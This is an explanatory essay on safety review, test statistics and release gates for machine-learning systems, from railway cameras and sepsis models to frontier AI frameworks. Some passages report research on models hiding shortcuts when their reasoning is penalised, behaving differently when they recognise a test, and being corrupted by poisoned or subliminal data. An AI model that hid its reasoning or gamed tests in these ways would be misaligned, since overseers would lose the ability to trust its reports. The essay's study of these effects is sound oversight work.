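Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training. Most of the gain evidently remained after the filtering. The filter may have missed some security material, or a model that becomes good at programming may also become good at attacking programs. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and a better filter would help only with the first.

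A panel that saw only the data report would have learned that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material, and might have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at cyberattacks. The comparison between two versions of the model corrects this mistake. Such comparisons are rare, as Maier says, but review panels could ask for more of them. For example, the crossing camera's team could train its network with and without a doubtful batch of pictures and compare the errors. This may take only days for a small network, but few companies would pay to do it for a model the size of K3.1 Pro unless a regulator or a customer insisted.

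### The training objective needs a review too

Even a perfect data set does not fully determine how a model will behave, because training also depends on how the loss measures error. In an obstacle-detecting camera, the weight given to a missed obstacle relative to a false alarm can be a single number in a settings file, which a data review would not examine. If the loss counts both errors equally, a well-trained network will tend to report an obstacle once the probability of one exceeds 50 per cent. If a miss counts ten times as much, a network trained on the same pictures will tend to report one from about 9 per cent (1 ÷ 11).

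Developers often train large language models with rewards and penalties instead of labelled answers, and mistakes in these can be harder to see. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to satisfy an automatic test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

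Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. A developer reading the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

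In a comparable run, Google calculated the penalty without the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts roughly as much as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the other model to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a bigger model, since Google analysed one small run that it had not designed as an experiment.

A reviewer could have read every task in that run without finding the fault. To find it, a panel needs a list of every reward and penalty, with the exact part of the model's output that each one covers. The panel can then test the scoring program on a few answers written by hand. One might contain reasoning that mentions a shortcut and rejects it, followed by an honest solution. If that answer loses points, the penalty covers too much of the output.

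### When nobody can read the data

A panel can look through a fair sample of the crossing camera's pictures, but sampling a large language model's training text is unlikely to reveal the kind of corruption that Souly and colleagues studied. If 300 documents in a collection of 100 million are corrupted, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding even one. If the collection grows tenfold and the number of corrupted documents stays the same, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent, while those documents may affect the model about as much as before.

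Reviewing data on this scale is more useful when the panel has a record of where the documents came from, because it can then choose which ones to read. Suppose 99 million documents came from publishers who control what they print, and 1 million from websites that anyone can edit. If all the corrupted documents are from the open websites, reading 10,000 documents from those sites gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, about thirty times the chance from reading 10,000 documents drawn from the whole collection. The reviewer still has to recognise a corrupted document, and a determined attacker might get into a trusted source, so the panel shouldn't review only the open websites.

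Provenance is even more important for data that look ordinary even on close reading. In the subliminal learning experiments, a reader could see nothing wrong with the number lists, but a record of which model wrote them would have led a reviewer to that model and its instructions. The record should also cover how that model acquired its habits. Tang and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference by training it on documents that stated the preference. When they moved the statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher remained about as biased, but its students picked up much less of the bias. So testing a teacher's behaviour is not enough to predict what it will pass on.

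Programs can scan every document, but a panel should ask how reliably they catch bad ones. The team could plant 100 known bad documents in a copy of the collection and count how many the filter removes. If it removes 90, it probably misses about a tenth of similar documents in the real data. This test doesn't measure how well the filter catches kinds of corruption that nobody thought to plant.

After training, engineers can also try to trace a bad answer back to the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses training-data attribution, which estimates how much individual examples contributed to what a model does. These estimates come too late for a review before training, but they make it easier to decide which sources to examine before the next version, if the team has recorded each example's source.

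### Models from suppliers

Many teams will never see the original training data, because they download or buy a model and then train it a little further on their own examples. If a railway adds 5,000 pictures to a network that somebody else trained on millions, it can document every one of the 5,000 and still not know where most of the network's behaviour came from.

Anyone can study how a model with openly published weights behaves, but the weights contain no list of its training examples. Maier notes that Moonshot gave no general account of K3.1 Pro's training data in its announcement, though it was unusually frank about the security material.

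Aircraft makers also buy parts whose manufacture they can't inspect in full, so they approve the supplier, demand certificates and inspect the parts on arrival. A panel can ask a model's supplier for similar evidence. The supplier should disclose, in confidence if necessary, the exact version and its fingerprint, the main sources of data, and any other models that generated examples. If it claims to have removed something, it should provide test results for the finished model, as Moonshot did.

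Preferences passed most reliably between copies of the same model, so a team that uses a supplier's model to write training examples for a smaller one should check whether both descend from the same original. If they do, the team should use an unrelated model to write the examples if it can. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because Tang and colleagues also saw some transfer between unrelated models.

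If a supplier refuses to answer questions about the training data, the panel can rely only on tests of the model and on safeguards around it. For the level crossing, the railway should photograph its own test obstacles at its own sites, because the supplier may have trained the network on any public test set. It should also give the camera a less critical role, for instance by letting radar stop the trains on its own. If the supplier can change the model over the internet, the contract should let the railway keep the version it tested, since an update could replace it overnight.

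## How much testing justifies a go decision?

A panel has to ask for tests of the finished camera, even if it has seen the training data. The number of tests it needs depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

The requirement for the crossing camera allows at most 1 miss in 1,000 obstacles in each combination of light and weather. A camera exactly at that limit has a miss rate p of 0.001. It detects any one obstacle with probability 1 − p, so it detects n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 100 obstacles. A perfect score on 100 obstacles is almost no evidence that a camera meets the requirement, since a considerably worse camera would usually achieve it too.

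The panel wants enough tests that a camera at or beyond the limit would rarely get through. If C is the confidence it wants, the chance of a clean run must be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the sample size (the inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative):

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses no more than 1 in 1,000 obstacles, the team must test it on 2,995 obstacles without a single miss (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives nearly the same answer. Repeating the test for each of twelve combinations of light and weather takes 35,940 obstacles. In the invented railway network, about 1,000 obstacles a year are on a crossing when a train is due, so waiting for real ones would take about 36 years, and staff will have to stage nearly all of them.

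The 95 per cent means that a camera at the limit would fail this test 95 times in 100. It is not the chance that a camera that passes is good, which also depends on what share of the supplier's cameras are bad. For example, if a supplier makes only bad cameras, every one that passes is bad.

Insisting on a perfect score is also hard on good cameras. A camera that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, ten times better than the railway requires, has a 74 per cent chance of a clean run in one combination but only a 3 per cent chance in all twelve. The team can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to allow a few misses and running more tests:

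| Misses allowed per combination | Obstacles per combination | Obstacles in all | Chance that the better camera passes all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 35,940 | 3% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 56,904 | 36% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 75,528 | 73% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 93,024 | 91% |

Every row gives the railway the same protection against accepting a bad camera. The extra tests make a good camera less likely to fail by bad luck, which would hurt the supplier and delay the railway by months. The panel has to choose the row before testing starts, because a team that plans for no misses, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,742 obstacles gets a second chance that the calculation doesn't include.

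### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that each obstacle is an independent draw from the conditions the camera will face. Obstacles at the same site share a background, a camera angle and often the weather, so they partly repeat one another. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation within a group. If the team stages 150 obstacles at each of 20 sites and the correlation is only 0.05, its 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 355 independent ones. If the camera then misses none of the obstacles, the results support an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly 1 in 120. Adding sites would help far more than adding obstacles at each site.

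The test obstacles also have to come from the population the system will encounter in use. If staff stage tests with mannequins and parked vans, the results apply only to those objects. A larger sample doesn't correct this, and can make it worse by giving the panel a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The problem is most serious for unfamiliar objects, which the team can't sample in advance.

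Finally, the component must stay the same during the test and afterwards, and each test needs a reliable right answer.

### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a camera at the limit correctly fails, and the team retrains it but the new version is no better. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. If the team makes ten attempts, each on fresh obstacles, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If the tenth camera passes and the panel sees only that report, it will see that the camera detected all 2,995 obstacles and have no reason to doubt the result. The panel therefore needs a record of every attempt.

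The panel could also make later attempts harder. It might allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass on the first attempt, 1.25 per cent on the second, and halve it for each later attempt, so that the total stays below 5 per cent however often the team returns. A clean run on the first attempt would then require 3,688 obstacles in each combination, and each later attempt would require about 693 more than the one before. The team could still retrain, but the extra testing would discourage it from doing so without a real improvement.

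New obstacles are expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse old ones. If ten cameras face the same obstacles and tend to miss the same ones, they will mostly pass or fail together, and the 40 per cent figure is too high. But if the engineers use the test set as tuning data, examining the missed obstacles and training on similar pictures until the camera misses none of them, the chance of eventually passing approaches 100 per cent, regardless of how well the camera detects other obstacles.

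The team needs to see some failures to fix them. Someone outside the team can keep the test set, run the tests, give the team the obstacles the system missed, and replace those with new ones from the same conditions. The team learns something about the test set even from a "pass" or "fail", so the whole set should be replaced after many attempts.

Testing a language model can change the behaviour being measured. In their work on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, because engineers had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Regulators caught the cars by measuring emissions on the road. For a language model, a panel can ask for tests built from records of real use and a count of how often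 the model's reasoning mentions being tested. A low count is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Even 10,000 obvious tests would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Retraining causes problems even when nobody is trying to beat the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. All 50 did about equally well on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The researchers then tested them on altered versions of the test pictures. On heavily pixelated ones, the average fell to 19.7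 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

The fall in the average is a familiar effect of distribution shift. The wider spread comes from underspecification. The training data and the standard test did not determine how a network should treat pixelated pictures, so the networks' treatment of them varied by chance. The standard scores barely predicted which networks would handle these pictures best. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures but on 51 per cent of those in another collection, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

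More data did not remove the problem. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, in 30 separate runs. Its accuracy on the standard test was 86.2 per cent, and it did much better than the smaller network on altered pictures, so improving the test score was worthwhile. But on pictures with very low contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was still 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

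The medical examples are closer to what a review panel would see. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data but varied more on a fifth type. Only 287 photographs came from the fifth type, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation. A similar experiment on skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy for particular skin types varied more between versions than overall accuracy did, but small samples could account for most of this, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

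If a team tests one frozen network thoroughly under the conditions of use, underspecification doesn't invalidate the result, but the result may not carry over to a hospital with a different camera or to a retrained version. A panel can find out how serious this is by asking the team to train five or ten versions with different random seeds and stress-test them all under conditions chosen to be difficult. If the versions' results differ widely, the requirements or the data have left something important unspecified. The team will reasonably want to ship the version that did best, but it needs new stress tests to judge that version because it used the original ones to choose it.

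### What happened when hospitals checked

Developers usually choose the test data, the measure of success and the definition of a right answer. A well-known case from American hospitals shows how much these choices can matter. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, offered a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals used the model.

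Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

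Most of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model came from how a correct answer was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use once treatment has begun. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, it would raise about 190 alerts, of which 23 would be correct. It would miss the other 47 cases, which is consistent with the report in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds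 of sepsis patients.

Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who led it, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began. This explanation is more worrying for a review panel, because a larger test by Epic with the same definition would have produced the same flattering figure and more confidence in it. But the Michigan result came from one hospital, and others got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

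Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after the new model went into use. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests, and outperformed the old version at every site.

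The four systems could not have shared one approval, though. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's setting. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged at these settings had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. The 60 per cent also excludes patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was ready, because the model's early scores are unreliable. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

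### Recalls and missing clinical tests

The sepsis studies concern one product, whereas Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recalls among the 950 AI devices mentioned earlier. They grouped the devices by the clinical validation reported in the FDA's public summary: none, a test on existing patient data, or a trial on new patients. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The share of recalls that came within a year of clearance was about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

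That route, called 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how, when each device is compared with an earlier one, a lack of evidence for the earlier device can carry over to the next.

The link between missing tests and recalls is less certain than the first study suggests. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found 43 recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of software-only devices, and a scanner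 can fail for reasons unrelated to machine learning. In a model that adjusted for such differences, a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap almost entirely.

Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls. Careful companies may both test more and build better products, and a product that nobody checks after sale may have faults without ever being recalled. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study, so having one doesn't rule out a recall. Details of the study design were available for only 4 of those 13. On this evidence, a panel has good reason to require results from a hospital the developer didn't choose, but it shouldn't expect this requirement to cut recalls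 by a factor of three.

### Guarantees from theory

Among EASA's objectives for learning is a generalisation bound, the limit on how much worse a model can do on new cases than in development. One of the simplest versions is:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, M is the number of models that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the limit doesn't hold. M matters because a program that can choose among more models is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

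A network with a million 8-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 8,000,000 forms, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With 60,000 training images and δ at 5 per cent, the added term is 6.8, so the true error rate is at most 680 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 28 billion images. By contrast, when a team tests one finished model on held-out data, M is 1, and 10,000 images reduce the term to 1.2 percentage points.

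*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) describes a way to get better bounds, the PAC-Bayes approach, which treats the network as a random sample from a distribution of networks. Researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks by adjusting parts of the calculation, such as the distribution assumed before training.

EASA needed to know whether companies could provide useful bounds in practice. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out a two-year research project, MLEAP, which EASA managed. The team first tried several published bounds on six networks that sort small pictures of clothes into ten types. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* reports the results as loss, where a network that considers all ten types equally likely scores 2.3. The measured gap in loss between training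 and test data was at most 0.4, while the bounds calculated after training ranged from 1.2 to 147.

The team then rebuilt one network with far fewer weights, and some of the bounds fell below 1. Accuracy dropped from 91 to 89 per cent, so the company would be giving up some performance for a better guarantee. The guarantee was still poor, since one of the bounds amounted to a guarantee that the network would give the right answer an average probability of about 37 per cent.

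The results for aviation depended heavily on the size of the network:

| Task | Weights | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |
| Advising drones how to avoid a collision | About 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size, and the collision-avoidance result appears to support this. But the collision-avoidance networks only compress an existing table of the right answers, so the team can check them against the table and has little need for a bound. Even for these networks, a small average error isn't enough. The system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted cost, and the costs may differ by only 1 per cent, so a slight error in each can lead it to pick the wrong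 one.

The full report notes that, for the larger networks, a company could formally meet EASA's objective of verifying its bound on test data. The measured gap will certainly be smaller than a bound of 4,642. A reviewer who only checks that the document exists would approve it, so the panel should ask for the number and compare it with the worst possible score. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction, which gives a range of possible answers for each prediction and controls how often the right answer falls outside that range. These are the contractors' own views, and EASA isn't committed to them. All these bounds also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so even a tight bound doesn't protect against distribution shift.

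### One failure in a billion hours

For large aircraft, regulators expect a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The calculation for the crossing camera applies to hours as well as obstacles. To show a rate of one in a billion with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take about 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

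Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead people to expect. If the engineers know nothing else about a system that has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is:

t ÷ (t + s)

After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours is only one half, and the chance of a billion more is 1 in 100,000. Anyone who is much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test.

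Simulation can accumulate test hours faster, but the claim then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world, and nobody can check that to one part in a billion. Adding a backup system reduces the testing needed only if the two systems fail independently. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that separately written programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as a single system would need. There is even less reason to assume independence between two networks trained on similar pictures.

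Airliners nevertheless fly with software in critical roles. Their makers rely on simple designs, on tracing and reviewing every line, and on decades of experience with similar systems, and don't claim to have measured the software's failure rate. A learned component has much less of this "something other than the test". Mathematical proof could in principle make up for that, but the National Academies report that existing methods don't scale to large networks. This lack of other evidence is a stronger reason for EASA's ban on learned components at levels A and B than any particular bad test result.

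### A guard around the component

Engineers can still use a learned component if something simpler prevents its mistakes from doing harm. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) calls this a "safety cage", a set of rules that should block every path to a catastrophe. A rule can forbid or force a change. For example, if a learned controller commands more pressure than a spacecraft's pipes can take, a few lines of ordinary code can block the command. That code is short enough to trace and review in the usual way, and it works whatever caused the controller's mistake.

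This is easy because a pressure above the limit is always wrong. The handbook's example of a lunar lander is harder. A network estimates the height above the surface, and the lander fires its engines accordingly. Firing too early wastes fuel, and firing too late causes a crash. An estimate of 500 metres looks normal even when the true height is 50, so the guard needs its own source of information. The engineers could run a conventional algorithm alongside the network, compare the two estimates, and give the conventional one more weight as the lander descends. They would also check whether the sensor readings resemble the training data.

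ECSS advises against using one learned component to guard another, since both may fail for the same reason. Contrary to this advice, the guard in the emergency brake SMIRK was partly a neural network, and it rejected the construction worker. According to the handbook, a guard can also be so strict that it removes the benefit of the network, or so loose that it lets errors through. It must react in time, and switching to the backup can itself put the system in a dangerous state. ECSS expects better methods to make such guards unnecessary one day, but for now it excludes software in the most critical category from the handbook.

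At the level crossing, radar could act as the guard. If it catches nine in ten of the obstacles the camera misses, the camera is allowed to miss 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and a clean run takes 299 obstacles per combination instead of 2,995. But the team also has to show that the radar catches nine in ten of the obstacles the camera misses, which may be small, low or half buried in snow, and so hard for radar too. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 camera misses, all caught by the radar. If the camera misses 1 in 100, the team needs about 2,900 obstacles to get 29 misses, almost as many as it would need to test the camera without radar.

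The guard therefore reduces the testing needed only if the panel has other grounds for trusting it. The panel has some for radar, because fog that blinds a camera barely affects radar, and engineers can calculate how strongly a person or a car reflects the signal. They can't make a similar calculation for the network. If the railway needs a failure rate too low to verify by testing, the panel should ask whether the radar and signals would keep people safe even if the camera gave the worst possible output every time. If they would, the camera is needed only to reduce needless stops, and a few hundred tests may well be enough for that.

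## Who decides, and do gates stop systems that should not ship?

The railway has finished testing its crossing camera. The camera detected every obstacle in eleven of the twelve combinations of light and weather, but in fog at night it missed 1 out of 2,995. The plan allowed no misses. With one miss in a test of that size, the railway can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 630, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The project manager still argues that 1 in 2,995 is well within the limit, and the new timetable starts in a week. Whether the camera goes into service depends on who decides and what they agreed beforehand.

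### What a sound decision needs

The panel should have written down both the pass mark and what would happen if the system missed it before anyone saw a result. Teams easily forget the second part. If the plan sets only the pass mark, the project manager can concede that the camera failed and still argue that the failure needn't delay the opening.

One named person should make the decision. In a committee, each member can assume somebody else has checked the results of the fog tests. The project manager is a poor choice, because a late opening would cause the manager trouble next week, whereas a collision might happen years after the manager has moved to another job.

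The reviewers should not answer to the project. If five reviewers work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five rely on the same briefing from the project, that chance may be little better than 30 per cent. A reviewer whose promotion depends on the project manager also has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

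Objections have to reach the person who decides. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who approved the launch had not known about the engineers' continuing opposition. Such a failure is harder to repeat if a reviewer can attach a written objection to the decision record and the decision-maker has to answer it in writing.

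Finally, a conditional approval needs an expiry date. The railway might approve the camera until 31 March for everything except fog at night, with the signals staying at stop on foggy nights. If the team hasn't passed a new fog test by then, the whole approval lapses. Without the date, nobody would have to finish the work, and the restriction would be dropped once somebody found it inconvenient.

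### Aviation, medicine and banking

For an airliner, the regulator makes the final decision by issuing a type certificate, but the FAA lets authorised employees of American manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. A US House committee investigating the 737 MAX obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees in this role reported possible undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and bars their managers from interfering with their work, but Boeing still pays their salaries.

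Medical device manufacturers pick their own reviewers, but the FDA decides whether a device may go on sale, except for lower-risk devices. It bases this decision mostly on evidence the manufacturer gathered. An approved change plan gives part of the FDA's authority back to the manufacturer.

Banks decide for themselves whether to use a model. They use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate losses, and American regulators have long expected them to have each important model validated. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaces 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its most useful idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. These experts need the right knowledge,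 enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. Design review rules often cover knowledge and independence but neglect standing, and experts cannot affect a decision if the business can ignore them.

The rest of the guidance is looser. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model first if it considers the model's limitations, informs the people affected and adds suitable controls. The Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, but sets no deadline for completing the validation. It also holds that the rigour of a validation matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation. That may be true if the department is unusually honest, but it gives a bank little reason to move its validators out of the business unit that wants the model.

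Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's old credit-scoring formula but not a new agent that handles customers' complaints, although the bank is still supposed to choose suitable controls for the agent. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about such models.

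### Thresholds for what a model could do

A general-purpose model has no single function, so nobody can write a limit on missed obstacles for it. Developers instead decide which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and test for those. Unlike a brake, which passes if it performs well enough, a language model needs extra safeguards if it performs too well, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon. Careless testing tends to produce low scores, which let the model through. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people could get out of it.

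OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High threshold, and also during development for those that reach the Critical threshold.

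Before a release, OpenAI compares scores from automatic tests with levels set in advance. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders and staff reviews the results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. OpenAI states that this person can decide without the group, which can't "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

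Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers the production of known and of novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models in important settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than one for each release, but it also separately analyses any new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board.

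Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are strict. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers may not have close personal relationships there, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to obtain a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits something important. The reviewers also receive the report around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so management may already have decided by then. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

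Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, according to an updated version of Google DeepMind (2025). At the end of each assessment, the company explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before broad release. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new section on governance thin.

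| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by models and automated research | High or Critical capability in three areas | Critical capability levels, with lower tracked levels in some areas |
| Evidence | Regular risk reports, and separate analyses of much stronger models | A report on capabilities and, above a threshold, one on safeguards | Early-warning tests, a risk assessment and a safety case |
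| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they name | Internal governance body |
| Outside check | Compulsory review in narrow circumstances | Testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "available and feasible" | Limited, according to the commentary |

In all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to release it. This is also true of banks, but banks have supervisors who can act against unsafe practices. Governments have started to regulate the frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

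### Thresholds that move

A panel can fix the crossing camera's limit years in advance because everyone knows what a missed obstacle is. "Automated AI research" is much harder to define. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy, and it changed the threshold's definition again in April and July.

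Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If AI made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady overall pace may simply continue. This argument is reasonable, and correcting a bad definition is better than enforcing it. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it is treating the threshold as a matter for judgement, and outsiders can't treat it as an exit criterion.

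The rewrite also changed what happens above a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good.

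Anthropic's promise to pause does not cover a close race with a careless competitor. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it makes no promise for this one, where the commercial pressure to continue would probably be greatest. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. If rivals' risks play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, so more people outside day-to-day management have to agree.

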